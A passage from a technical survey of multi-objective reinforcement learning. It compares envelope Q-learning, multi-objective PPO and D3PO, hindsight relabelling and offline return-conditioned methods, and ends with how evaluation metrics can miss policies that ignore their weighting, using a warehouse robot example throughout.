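| Current and past weighting | 0.253 | 0.222 |
| Current weighting only | 0.347 | 0.221 |
| Past weightings only | 0.288 | 0.278 |
| Past weightings only, one combined value per action | 0.338 | 0.435 |
| No weighting input | 0.324 | 0.398 |
| A stored set of separate networks | 0.255 | 0.718 |

When the weights jumped, an agent trained only on the current weighting did worse than one that was never given the weighting. When they drifted, the second term made no difference, presumably because the agent kept meeting new weightings anyway. The methods in the third and fourth rows choose weightings in the same way, but the one that predicts a single combined value had much higher regret than the one that predicts each objective separately, especially when the weights drifted.

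Each target in this method uses only what the network predicts under the same weighting. Yang and colleagues saw a missed opportunity here, because the agent may already have found a good plan while training on a different one. Their method, envelope Q-learning, searches over weightings as well as actions:

y(w) = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w\*), where a\* and w\* together maximize w · Q(s′, a, w′) over all a and w′

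The envelope update still scores plans with the user's weighting w, but it can take the plan from any weighting w′. Suppose the warehouse network currently follows policy D at equal weights, for a score of 5.5, but has discovered policy B while training with a weight of 0.6 on crates. B would score 6.5 at equal weights. The ordinary update would have to rediscover B by trial and error, whereas the envelope update adopts B's value at once. In practice, the envelope update searches only a batch of randomly drawn weightings.

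Because the best policy changes in steps, Yang and colleagues combine two losses to make the target easier to fit:

L = (1 − λ) ‖y − Q‖² + λ |w · y − w · Q|

Training begins with λ = 0, which makes the network match the whole return vector, and gradually raises λ to 1, after which only the weighted score matters.

They also proved that repeated envelope updates converge. Each update multiplies the distance between any two value functions by at most γ, where the distance is the largest difference in weighted score over all states, actions and weightings. Two value functions can differ and still have zero distance, because the distance depends only on weighted scores. At a weight of 4/11 on crates, for example, B and C tie, and either is consistent with the theorem. The proof assumes exact updates over all weightings, which a neural network trained on samples does not perform.

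Yang and colleagues found that envelope Q-learning beat the ordinary update in all four domains they tested. The margin was tiny on the simple Deep Sea Treasure task. In a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, envelope Q-learning had an average weighted score of 321, compared with 163 for the ordinary update, though results varied a lot between runs. In Fruit Tree Navigation, an agent walks down a branching tree to one of 64 fruits, each of which is best for some weighting of six nutrients. Envelope Q-learning scored 0.99 out of 1 for how well its solutions matched the full set of best ones, and the ordinary update scored 0.91. Both methods did worse with 128 fruits.

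Other groups have had more trouble with envelope Q-learning. Terekhov and Gulcehre found that it sometimes did well early in training and collapsed later, so they reported its best result instead of its last. Liu and colleagues report that it found only one policy in the 64-fruit task, which is hard to reconcile with the original result. Taking the maximum over more options may partly explain the collapses, because it makes the targets more optimistic, and an overestimate under one weighting can then spread to others.

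### Policy gradients with several advantages

Q-learning has to compare every available action, which is impractical when an action is a set of continuous motor forces. Most work on simulated robots therefore uses policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Terekhov and Gulcehre's multi-objective version changes ordinary PPO in only a few places:

1. Draw a weighting w at random, run the policy π(a | s, w) and record the reward vector at each step.
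2. For each objective i, subtract the critic's prediction from the return that followed, which gives an advantage Aᵢ.
3. Divide each advantage by a running estimate σᵢ of the spread of that objective's returns, and combine them: A = Σᵢ wᵢAᵢ/σᵢ.
4. Update the policy to increase min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A ), where ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.
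5. Update the critic to predict each objective's return more accurately.

The clipping in step 4 limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. With ε = 0.2, once a good action has become 20 per cent more likely, the update stops raising its probability.

The method also needs to keep the policy exploring. PPO usually encourages this with a small bonus for randomness, and the size of that bonus was critical on Minecart. All twelve configurations that Terekhov and Gulcehre tried with a coefficient of 0.001 collapsed, while 0.01 worked well. They replaced the fixed bonus with a target level of randomness that falls during training, and adjusted the coefficient automatically to keep the policy near the target. Three different schedules for the target gave nearly the same results.

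With the multi-body network, this version of PPO scored higher than envelope Q-learning on Minecart in hypervolume (133 against 105) but lower in expected utility (0.27 against 0.34). Terekhov and Gulcehre attribute part of the hypervolume advantage to testing their policies with random actions, which cover more of the Pareto front.

Like normalizing the rewards, step 3 alters the weighting, because the policy trains with weights proportional to wᵢ/σᵢ. If crates have a spread of 5 and charge a spread of 1, a request for equal weights becomes roughly 0.17 on crates and 0.83 on charge. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) prove in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* that normalizing each objective separately distorts the weighting in a way that depends on the policy. If the spreads all differ, only single-objective weightings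 stay unchanged. Normalizing after the weighted sum, as Janwani and colleagues do, avoids the problem because it multiplies every objective by the same factor.

With that order, the designer has to choose sensible units in advance, which is extra work but keeps the exchange rate between objectives fixed during training.

Madabushi and colleagues found that normalizing advantages across all their robot bodies together made the policy collapse into acting much the same whatever body it had. Normalizing separately for each body solved the problem. A batch that mixes very different weightings might cause the same collapse, though Madabushi and colleagues did not test this.

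Some rewards should count regardless of the user's weights. *PCHC* (2026), a system for controlling humanoid robots, adds a separate advantage for essential task requirements to the weighted objectives, so the user's weights adjust the style of movement without removing the incentive to do the task.

Training weightings drawn evenly across the range rarely put nearly all the weight on a single objective, and Terekhov and Gulcehre saw stray results near those extremes even in Deep Sea Treasure. Janwani and colleagues reserve some of their parallel simulations for the single-objective weightings. They also found that running a few weightings many times each often worked better than running thousands once each, probably because averaging over repeated runs makes the updates less noisy.

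### When objectives pull in opposite directions

An action that helps one objective often hurts another. Ambadkar and colleagues measured this conflict in training on simulated robots and a building's heating system. In 36 to 53 per cent of training steps, the updates for two objectives pointed in opposing directions. Adding the weighted advantages together before the update cancelled out 60 to 65 per cent of their total size.

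Their method, D3PO, keeps the objectives apart for longer. It uses a critic with one output per objective, computes a separate clipped PPO term for each, and applies the weights only at the end:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · mean of min( ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ )

Their example has equal weights and an action with advantages of +1 and −0.9. The weighted advantages sum to 0.05, while their absolute values sum to 0.95, so about 95 per cent of the signal cancels out. The near-zero sum is correct, because an operator with equal weights should be almost indifferent to this action. Much of the 60 to 65 per cent loss therefore reflects the trade-off itself and need not do any harm.

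The paper's analysis supports this reading. Early and late weighting give the same update unless ρ is outside the clipping range and the objectives' advantages have opposite signs. Suppose the action in the example has become more than 20 per cent more likely. With early weighting, the combined advantage is positive, so clipping stops the update. With late weighting, clipping stops only the first objective's update, and the second still lowers the action's probability with a strength of 0.45. If the action has instead become more than 20 per cent less likely, early weighting raises its probability with a strength of 0.05 and late weighting with a strength of 0.5.

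Ambadkar and colleagues describe the extra push as a valid signal that early weighting discards. It could equally be described as a restraint on the policy, because when objectives disagree about an action, late weighting pulls the policy back towards its previous behaviour much harder than early weighting does, whichever way the policy has moved. That could well make training steadier without giving the agent better information about the trade-off.

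It helps, whatever the explanation. The table compares hypervolume, in units of 100,000, for three versions trained for 1.5 million steps, all with the penalty described below.

| Task | Weight first, then clip | Normalize each objective, weight, then clip | Clip each objective, then weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1.50 | 2.67 | 3.76 |
| Ant | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.91 |
| Hopper | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.30 |

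Most of the gain on Ant comes from clipping separately, while the differences on Hopper are within the noise. The paper attributes most of the gain on Humanoid to separate clipping, but normalization contributes slightly more in its figures (1.17 against 1.09).

In *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) deal with conflict between objectives by changing the direction of the update. (This is a different Yang from the one behind envelope Q-learning.) Their method, PreCo, computes a separate gradient for each objective and combines them using multi-objective optimization, with an added term that keeps the result close to the trade-off the user asked for. They report significantly better controllability than earlier methods on tasks with up to six objectives, and they analyze convergence and controllability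 theoretically.

PreCo did less well in a comparison with D3PO run by Ambadkar and colleagues, who developed D3PO. On Humanoid, PreCo's hypervolume was 1.98, against 4.03 for D3PO, and it learned only a single behaviour. On the heating task, which has nine objectives, it had not finished after five days. They attribute its slowness to an optimization problem it must solve at every update. The comparison measured hypervolume and expected utility, neither of which isolates how well the agent follows the requested trade-off, which was PreCo's main aim.

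### Penalizing similar behaviour

The other part of D3PO is a penalty against collapse. For each weighting w in training, the method picks a nearby one, w′, by adding a little noise. It then compares the policy's action probabilities under the two using the KL divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when two distributions are identical:

penalty = mean of ( KL( π(· | s, w), π(· | s, w′) ) − α‖w − w′‖₁ )²

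The last term is the distance between the weightings, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The penalty is smallest when the difference in behaviour equals α times this distance. D3PO uses α = 1 and adds the penalty to the training loss with a coefficient of 0.01.

In the warehouse, moving the weight on crates from 0.50 to 0.52 should not change the behaviour, because B is best at both settings. But the distance between those weightings is 0.04, so the penalty pushes the policy towards a divergence of 0.04. If the action is a single motor force drawn from a bell curve, this means shifting the curve's centre by 0.28 standard deviations. A change in any direction also satisfies the penalty, so a policy can meet it by varying something irrelevant to both objectives.

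The divergence and its target also scale differently with the distance between two weightings. For a policy that varies smoothly, halving that distance cuts the divergence to about a quarter but the target only to half. Such a policy can match the target at just one distance, so the amount of noise used to pick w′ determines how sensitive the policy is supposed to be. The continuity theorem of Kubo and colleagues only limits how fast the best returns can change, so it permits flat stretches, which D3PO's penalty discourages.

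Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge the problem for tasks with few optimal policies, but argue that the main objective will outweigh the penalty there. The arithmetic supports their argument, because a policy that stays at B when the weight moves from 0.50 to 0.52 incurs a penalty of 0.01 × 0.04², or 0.000016, far too little to justify giving up crates or charge.

Their ablations, again with 1.5 million training steps and hypervolume in units of 100,000, show how much the penalty contributes:

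| Task | Full D3PO | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.76 | 2.32 |
| Ant | 1.91 | 1.86 |
| Hopper | 1.30 | 1.22 |

Removing the penalty made the policy collapse to a single behaviour on Humanoid but made almost no difference on Ant. On Humanoid, every value of the penalty's coefficient α from 0.01 to 1 gave a hypervolume of about 3.7. Setting α to zero rewards identical behaviour and caused the same collapse, while raising it to 10 reduced hypervolume to 3.20.

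It is unclear why such a small term matters so much on Humanoid. The term probably preserves the small differences that a new network starts with until they become useful in training. It can't reverse a collapse that has already happened, because the KL divergence is at its minimum, with zero gradient, when two distributions are identical.

Minecart, where seven policies cover every weighting, is the best available test on a task with flat stretches. D3PO had the highest hypervolume and expected utility of the three methods compared on it, so the penalty did no obvious harm. But Ambadkar and colleagues did not run Minecart without the penalty. They also report a sparsity (the average gap between neighbouring solutions) that rounds to zero, a result they interpret as a sign of collapse on Humanoid, so it is uncertain whether the agent learned all seven policies.

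After the full five million steps, D3PO had the highest hypervolume and expected utility on all six continuous tasks. Its hypervolume was 4.03 on Humanoid, against 2.08 for the best alternative, and 2.88 on Ant with two objectives, against 1.17. The lead was smaller on the heating task, at 22 per cent for hypervolume and 2 per cent for expected utility. Ambadkar and colleagues also tried several non-linear rules inside PPO to reach points that weighted sums miss, but each made training unstable or lost the benefit.

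### One network or a set of specialists

The strongest alternative to D3PO on Humanoid was C-MORL, which trains up to 200 separate policies. Both methods had the same number of simulation steps, so D3PO's advantage suggests that sharing one network makes better use of limited experience. Ambadkar and colleagues note that earlier results for C-MORL and for PG-MORL, another method that trains many policies, had used six to eight times more steps than stated, because each parallel process used the full number of steps. With that much more experience, separate policies might close the gap.

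Abels and colleagues compared a stored set of specialist networks with one network conditioned on the weights. When the weights stayed fixed for 50,000 steps at a time, the stored set learned more slowly but did as well overall. When the weights kept drifting, no specialist had time to become good, and the stored set had more than three times the conditioned network's regret.

Specialists can still outperform a conditioned network on some tasks. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the conditioned network PD-MORL had a larger hypervolume than PG-MORL on four of five robots, but a smaller one on Hopper (18.8 million against 20.2 million). In Doom, the specialist still scored slightly higher on the weights it was trained on. Neither hypervolume nor an average over weightings measures how much performance a user with one weighting loses by using the conditioned policy instead of a specialist.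 Measuring that loss would require training a specialist on each of several weightings until it stops improving, then comparing it with the conditioned policy on the same weighting.

For Ant with two objectives, D3PO has 23,314 parameters, while C-MORL's full set of networks has 3.8 million. But even the full set takes up only 14 megabytes, which is trivial on most computers, so the memory saving matters only when each network is large or the device is very small.

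Training time used to be a stronger argument against conditioned policies. AMOR took five days to train on a task with seven objectives. Janwani and colleagues trained their hypernetwork in about two hours and eleven minutes on a simulated humanoid with six objectives, including energy use, smoothness and arm swing. The tasks and hardware differed, but a designer can now retrain several times while adjusting the rewards.

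For a problem like the warehouse, where three policies cover every weighted sum, a library is still the better choice because anyone can read its table of returns. A conditioned policy suits problems with many objectives or weights that keep changing, and it can recover some of the library's transparency. After training, the designer can run the policy at many weightings and record the return vector from each. Madabushi and colleagues search over weightings in a similar way, because the policy sometimes gives the best result for a user's weighting when its input is a slightly different one. A lookup table built this way would correct small errors in how the network responds to its input, provided the network produces the good behaviours at some weighting.

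## Reusing old experience and learning from logged data

One recorded step can train a critic on many weightings if the agent stores the reward vector r, not just the weighted score. Suppose the warehouse robot delivers a crate and uses two units of charge, so that r = (1, −2). With a weight of 0.8 on crates and the rest on charge, the step scores 0.4. With a weight of 0.3 on crates, it scores −1.1. The recorded next state is the same in both cases because the weights don't affect how the warehouse works.

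Reusing steps in this way suits only off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose. PPO needs experience from roughly the current policy, so it discards its data after a few updates.

Recomputing the rewards changes the scores but not the states the robot visited. If the robot spent every shift saving charge at its dock, its records contain nothing about the far shelves, and changing the weights won't show how long a trip there takes. The critic's value estimates for such trips are then extrapolated from other data, and because Q-learning picks the action with the highest predicted value, it tends to favour estimates that are too high.

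### Keeping a varied store of experience

A replay buffer normally overwrites its oldest steps with new ones. If the weighting stays fixed for a long time, the buffer fills with one kind of behaviour, which can harm learning when the weighting changes. To address this, Abels and colleagues added a second buffer in a method called diverse experience replay. When the ordinary buffer is full, its oldest run becomes a candidate for the second. The method summarizes each run by its return vector and measures how far that vector is from its neighbours. It keeps a candidate only if adding it makes the stored returns more spread out, and when the second buffer is full, it drops the runs that add least to the spread.

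The second buffer stores whole runs because the critic learns backwards from the reward. In Minecart, the agent earns nothing for ore until it returns to base and sells it, so the value of digging has to pass back through every step of the return trip, which it can't do if a step is missing.

When the weights jumped every 50,000 steps, the second buffer cut the conditioned network's average regret from 0.253 to 0.180, and from 0.184 to 0.068 over the last 250,000 steps. When the weights drifted continuously, it made almost no difference (0.222 against 0.219), because the ordinary buffer already held varied experience. Drawing a new weighting for every training episode is closer to continuous drift, so diverse replay would probably help little there.

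### Acting on one weighting and learning about many

Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much an agent can learn about other reward weightings without ever acting on them. Their agent always acts under one fixed nominal reward and stores its components separately. About half of the training updates use the nominal reward. For the rest, the method multiplies each component's coefficient by a random factor between a quarter and four, recomputes the reward, and gives the new coefficients to the policy and critic as input.

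The main aim was to improve performance on the nominal objective, and it rose by about 10 per cent across 23 simulated control tasks. The extra rewards helped only when the critic was large enough. They brought no improvement with a network of 0.3 million parameters, but a clear improvement with one of 2.5 million. In a related experiment that used rewards from other tasks, the rewards least correlated with the nominal one tended to help most.

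The agent also became somewhat steerable. On three tasks, its average score on alternative objectives was 0.58, against 0.26 for an agent trained only on the nominal reward. Steerability fell as the requested objective moved further from the nominal one, as one might expect from the limit on visited states. Two of the three tests varied the target running speed or standing height, which are attribute levels. Only the third, which varied a penalty on the robot's actions, resembles a change of weighting.

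In a comparison on ten tasks with 500,000 steps each, an agent that explored under varied weightings did slightly better on the alternative objectives and worse on the nominal one. Nauman and colleagues' approach therefore suits an operator who nearly always wants the same trade-off and occasionally adjusts it, while exploring under varied weightings suits one who needs the full range of trade-offs.

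### Relabelling with the achieved trade-off

If any weighting can be paired with any stored step, the designer has to choose which weightings to use. One popular approach is based on hindsight experience replay, a method for goal-conditioned policies. If a robot sets out for dock 3 and ends up at dock 5, the method stores the trip again with dock 5 as the goal. The trip shows how to reach dock 5, so the agent can learn from it even though the robot missed its original goal.

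The equivalent for weightings replaces the requested weighting with the trade-off the agent achieved. The usual recipe takes the rewards from a step or a longer stretch, sets negative entries to zero, and divides by the total. However, earning a mixture of rewards does not show that any user would have wanted it, whereas arriving at a dock does show how to get there. Over a full shift in the warehouse, policy B earns (7, 6), so the recipe assigns it weights of about (0.54, 0.46), and B is the best policy for those weights. But the recipe assigns D's (4, 7) to (0.36, 0.64), and D is not the best policy at that weighting or any other. A robot that jams after one crate with a flat battery earns (1, 0), so the recipe gives crates a weight of 1, although policy A delivers ten.

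*Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shianifar, Schukat and Mason, 2025) nevertheless reports large gains from adding relabelled experience to CAPQL, the method that smooths behaviour with an entropy bonus. During an episode, the relabelling method can copy each step with random weightings close to the requested one. When the episode ends, it copies the steps again with a weighting based on the return vector the agent achieved.

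After 300,000 steps on six simulated robot tasks, with five runs each, hypervolume was higher in five tasks and expected utility was higher in four. On Humanoid, expected utility rose from 323 to 1,613 and hypervolume from 0.52 million to 9.63 million. On Cheetah, hypervolume was lower and expected utility was about the same.

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested relabelling with four algorithms, including CAPQL, on nine tasks, mostly with 16 runs per setting. Relabelling reduced expected utility in 19 of the 36 algorithm-task combinations, made no clear difference in 16, and increased it in one.

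They measured the harm as the difference between the average scores with and without relabelling, divided by the spread between runs. The worst case was −4.0, or four standard deviations. That figure depends on how consistent the runs are, so it does not measure how much performance the agent lost. The loss can be large. In one test of CAPQL on a two-objective Hopper, relabelling cut expected utility from 178 to 82.

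### How relabelling narrows training

Part of the harm comes from setting negative entries to zero. If the robot's second objective is the charge it uses, counted as a negative number, a shift might earn (7, −4). The recipe turns this into (7, 0) and then into weights of (1, 0). Relabelling therefore never puts weight on saving charge, however the robot behaves. On the four tasks with this problem, between 86 and 100 per cent of relabelled weightings either weighted the objectives equally or put all the weight on one.

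Bonin and colleagues fixed this by rescaling each objective between its lowest and highest values before computing the weights. For CAPQL, this removed the harm on a two-objective Ant (−1.41 to +0.04) and reduced it on Cheetah (−1.80 to −0.63). It did not help on Hopper, which has no such cost objective. The 19 harmful cases all come from the corrected version, so they need another explanation.

Their explanation concerns which weightings the critic sees:

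1. A user requests weightings from across the whole range, but a Hopper agent early in training falls over after a few dozen steps whatever the request.
2. These short episodes all achieve much the same trade-off, so relabelling assigns nearly the same weighting to all of them.
3. The critic trains mostly on that narrow group of weightings and becomes unreliable elsewhere.
4. The policy learns from the critic, so it gets poor guidance for most of the weightings that users request.

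Noise in the achieved trade-offs seems to explain little of the lost performance. Computing each trade-off from all the remaining rewards in the episode, which is much less noisy than using a single step, recovered only 7 per cent of the loss on Hopper. The critic's errors were also smaller on relabelled steps than on the originals in 34 of the 36 settings, and performance fell most where the critic fitted the relabelled data best. That makes sense if the problem is narrow training, since a few similar weightings are easier to fit than the full range.

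Replacing the requested weighting with a random one caused no detectable harm on either of the two tasks tested, including Hopper. This is strong evidence that the harm from relabelling comes from giving thousands of steps almost the same label. A relabelled step is still accurate, because the critic can use the reward vector to compute a correct score for any weighting.

They also varied the share of steps that received the achieved weighting, using CAPQL on Hopper:

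| Share of steps relabelled | Effect on expected utility, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 25% | +0.15 |
| 50% | +0.02 |
| 75% | −0.49 |
| 100% | −3.48 |

The critic stays useful across the range even if only a minority of steps have the requested weightings. Almost all the damage appears as the share of steps without them rises from 75 to 100 per cent.

Bonin and colleagues measured how widely the damage spreads by counting the weightings at which a policy earns less than 90 per cent of what it would earn without relabelling. In the harmed settings, these weightings made up an average of 69 per cent of the range. This share closely tracks the overall loss, but it would do so under almost any explanation, because both figures are calculated from the same returns. The location of the losses is a better test of their account. In three of the four clearly harmed settings they examined, performance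 held up near the achieved trade-off and dropped steeply elsewhere, as the account predicts. CAPQL on Hopper fits less well, because the policy still offered a variety of trade-offs but did worse at every weighting. "Collapse" is therefore a misleading name for that case.

### Mixing the two weightings

The repair is to combine the requested and achieved weightings:

w_used = 0.75 w_requested + 0.25 w_achieved

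Suppose the agent always achieves a trade-off with a weight of 0.9 on speed, while users request weights anywhere from 0 to 1. Full relabelling trains the critic only at 0.9, whereas mixing trains it on weights from 0.225 to 0.975, three quarters of the range. The critic must still extrapolate to the lowest weights on speed, but over a much shorter distance.

With the same coefficient of 0.25 everywhere, mixing met Bonin and colleagues' criteria for recovery in 16 of the 19 harmed settings. It cut the share of poorly served weightings from 69 to 6 per cent. In the one setting where relabelling had helped, mixing increased the benefit from 1.0 to 2.4 standard deviations, though it did some harm in one setting that full relabelling had left unaffected. In most cases, however, recovery means returning to the performance of an agent that never relabelled, so a designer with no particular reason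 to use achieved trade-offs can leave them out.

The two papers can both be right because they tested different amounts and kinds of relabelling. Shianifar and colleagues keep the original steps and use relabelled ones for 30 to 70 per cent of each training batch, which is mostly below the level at which performance drops sharply. Many of the relabelled copies have weightings close to the requested ones, so the critic still trains on the whole range of weightings. Their method can also filter out unsuitable labels or blend the achieved weighting with the requested one, which is the same idea as Bonin and colleagues' fix.

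It is less clear whether their formula avoids the problem with cost objectives. It applies log(1 + eˣ) to returns, which is a smooth version of setting negative returns to zero. A return of −5 becomes 0.007, so a large cost still gets almost no weight. The copies near the requested weighting may protect the method instead.

Bonin and colleagues found no effect for CAPQL on Humanoid, where Shianifar and colleagues had their largest gain. Training length may explain the difference, since that gain came mainly in the second half of 300,000 steps and Bonin and colleagues stopped at 150,000. Bonin and colleagues also describe relabelling inconsistently. They define it as storing a relabelled copy next to the original, but their analysis of the cliff treats the new weighting as a replacement. Shianifar and colleagues report only combined results for their two kinds of copies, so the gains could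 come entirely from ordinary recomputation at nearby weightings rather than from hindsight.

### Training from a fixed log

Sometimes the agent cannot act during training. A firm may have years of records from its warehouse robots but be unwilling to let an untrained policy control one. Learning from such records is called offline reinforcement learning.

Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, built D4MORL, a benchmark for this problem. It contains 1.8 million runs on six simulated robot tasks, five with two objectives and one with three. To generate the runs, they sampled many random weightings of the objectives and, for each one, used the best-matching policy from a large library of trained policies. The expert data follow these policies exactly, while the amateur data add random disturbances to the actions. The benchmark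 records the weighting used for each run.

The PEDA method trains a network to predict the action recorded in the log from the state, the weighting of the objectives and a target return for each objective. After training, the user supplies a weighting and target returns, and the network outputs the action that usually accompanied them. One version uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and another uses a simpler network.

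In the transformer version, Zhu and colleagues first gave the weighting as a separate item in the input sequence, but it tended to have little effect on the network's output. They got better results by attaching the weighting to every state, action and target return.

The target return must also be chosen. With a single objective, the usual choice is the highest possible return. Doing the same for every objective in the warehouse would mean requesting (10, 10), which combines A's crates with C's charge, and no policy achieves both. The log contains no such run, so the network would be extrapolating without evidence. PEDA instead learns which returns go with each weighting, so at equal weights it should request something close to B's (7, 6).

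On the expert data, the simpler network reached between 92 and 101 per cent of the hypervolume of the policies that produced the log. On the amateur data for Ant, its hypervolume exceeded theirs, at 6.07 million against 5.61 million. These are good results for imitation, but they depend on a log that already contains good behaviour for a wide range of weightings. MODULI, a later method, is designed for logs that lack whole ranges of weightings.

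### When a good outcome was only luck

Conditioning on a return has a deeper flaw, which *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates with a gambling task. The log contains three actions in equal numbers. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but loses enough the other half to average −2.5. The third is also a gamble and never gives exactly 1.

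Suppose the user asks for a return of 1. Two thirds of the logged runs that earned 1 took the safe action, and one third took the gamble and won. A network that imitates these runs will therefore gamble a third of the time, for an average return of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17. The safe action would have returned the requested 1. More data does not help, because the network learns which actions preceded this return, not which actions reliably produce it.

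Paster and colleagues proved that an agent trained this way can reliably achieve an outcome only if knowing the outcome gives no extra information about how the environment behaved. Returns don't meet this condition whenever chance affects them. For example, knowing that a gambler won reveals that the dice fell well.

Lucky runs can mislead in more ways when there are several objectives. Suppose a risky route in the warehouse earns (10, 8) half the time and (0, 0) otherwise. Its average of (5, 4) is worse than B on both objectives, but its lucky runs look better on both. An operator who requests (10, 8) would get the risky route.

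D4MORL is unlikely to reveal this flaw, because its tasks use the MuJoCo physics simulator, and Paster and colleagues describe MuJoCo locomotion as deterministic or nearly so. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) describes return conditioning as popular mainly in deterministic environments where near-expert examples are available. PEDA's results are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in a warehouse where people step into the robot's path.

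Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives a more favourable result that at first seems to contradict this. He analysed policies that imitate only the successful runs in a log, where each run either succeeds or fails, and proved that exact imitation never lowers the success rate. For a single decision, the relative improvement equals the variance of the success rates across the logged actions, divided by the square of their average.

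Both results hold in the gambling task. If success means earning 1, the three actions succeed with probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the log's success rate is 0.5. The variance of these probabilities is 1/6 and their squared average is 1/4, so imitation improves the success rate by two thirds, to 0.83. The average return is still negative, because a yes-or-no outcome does not reflect the size of the losses. Russo warns about this kind of mismatch when designers define success by setting a threshold on the return.

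The improvement can also be tiny. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time and appear equally often in the log. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, which is 1 per cent of the possible gain.

One way to correct for luck is to condition on average returns. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, groups runs so that knowing a run's group gives no information about chance events, then conditions on each group's average return. It scored 1.0 on the gambling task, compared with −0.02 for ordinary return conditioning, and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048, compared with 0.57. The other way is to go back to using a critic, whose estimates of average return include losing gambles as well as winning ones.

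### Using a critic without leaving the log

A critic trained on a log can still misjudge actions that the log doesn't contain, and the agent cannot try those actions to check the estimates. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy to choose actions to which the critic assigns a high weighted value, with a penalty for departing from the logged actions.

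With several objectives, this penalty can make policies with different weightings behave alike. Suppose half the logged robots turn left at a junction to fetch crates and half turn right to save charge. A penalty on the squared distance from both actions pulls every policy towards a point between them, whatever its weighting. Lin and colleagues trained two policies on the full log, each with all its weight on a different objective. The two earned very similar returns, and both did worse than the policies that had produced the data.

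One attempted fix trains the policy for each weighting only on runs whose achieved trade-off matches that weighting. The other uses a diffusion policy, a more flexible network that can represent turning left and turning right as separate options. The table shows hypervolume in millions.

| Task and data | Squared distance, all runs | Squared distance, matching runs | Diffusion, all runs | Diffusion, matching runs |
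|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, amateur | 3.78 | 5.49 | 6.15 | 6.13 |
| Cheetah, expert | 2.85 | 5.76 | 5.73 | 5.75 |
| Hopper, expert | 16.3 | 19.8 | 9.6 | 14.6 |

Matching makes a large difference to the simple penalty. The diffusion policy does well without it on Ant and Cheetah but not on Hopper.

The table shows matching at its strictest setting, which assigns every run the weighting it achieved. This is the full relabelling that did so much damage in Bonin and colleagues' experiments. It probably works here because the D4MORL runs come from trained policies spread across the whole range, so their achieved trade-offs are spread out too, whereas an agent that has just started learning falls in much the same way each time. This explanation fits Lin and colleagues' other experiments, where they switched matching off for logs from agents that had all pursued the same objective.

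Lin and colleagues built those logs, called MOSB, from existing records of robots trained on a single reward. They kept the states and actions and calculated separate rewards for speed and energy use, which makes MOSB a good test of recomputing rewards. On one Cheetah log, the diffusion policy reached a hypervolume of 32.5 million, against 12.1 million for the runs in the log and 17.1 million for PEDA's simpler network. On the matching Hopper log, the gain over the recorded runs was smaller, at 14.6 million against 12.2 million. PEDA was at a disadvantage because it requires the weighting behind each run, and here it had to use estimates.

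Lin and colleagues' method also used information from outside the log. The best penalty strength varies with the weighting, so they tuned it with 30 trial runs for each of the 101 weightings they tested, or about 3,000 runs in total. A firm that turned to logs because it could not risk experiments may be unable to carry out that many.

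## Testing whether the policy uses the weighting

However a policy was trained, a tester has to look at its returns under many weightings to judge whether it responds to them. Most papers condense those returns into two or three summary numbers, which can hide the fact that a policy ignores its weighting.

The warehouse example is small enough to check by hand. Policy A earns (10, 0), B earns (7, 6) and C earns (0, 10), with crates first and charge second. A tester sets the weight on crates to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and tries four robots:

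- The correct robot plays C, C, B, A and A, the best policy at each setting.
- The constant robot plays B every time.
- The reversed robot plays A, A, B, C and C.
- The faint robot plays B on at least 98 per cent of shifts. It plays C on 2 per cent of shifts at weight 0 and 1 per cent at 0.25, and A on 1 per cent at 0.75 and 2 per cent at 1.

| Measure | Correct | Constant | Reversed | Faint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
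| Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | 63 | 56 | 63 | 57 |
| Sparsity (lower counts as better) | 55 | undefined | 55 | 0.006 |
| Expected utility, ideal chooser | 8.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Expected utility, policy's own choice | 8.3 | 6.5 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Rank correlation, either objective | 0.95 | undefined | −0.95 | 1.00 |

### What each measure misses

With two objectives, hypervolume is the total area covered by the rectangles between each return vector and the reference point, with overlapping parts counted once. The calculation does not use the weighting that produced each return, so the reversed robot has the same hypervolume as the correct one.

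The constant robot reaches 89 per cent of the full hypervolume, but that figure depends on the reference point. From (0, 0), A and C cover no area because each earns nothing on one objective, so the constant robot ties with the correct one at 42. From (−10, −10), the constant robot gets 80 per cent. Hypervolume also rises when a policy is added that no user of a weighted sum would choose, such as D, which earns (4, 7) and raises the total from 63 to 67. For this reason, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* advises against hypervolume when users' preferences are linear. The problem gets worse with more objectives, where adding or removing one extreme point can change the hypervolume wildly, according to *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022).

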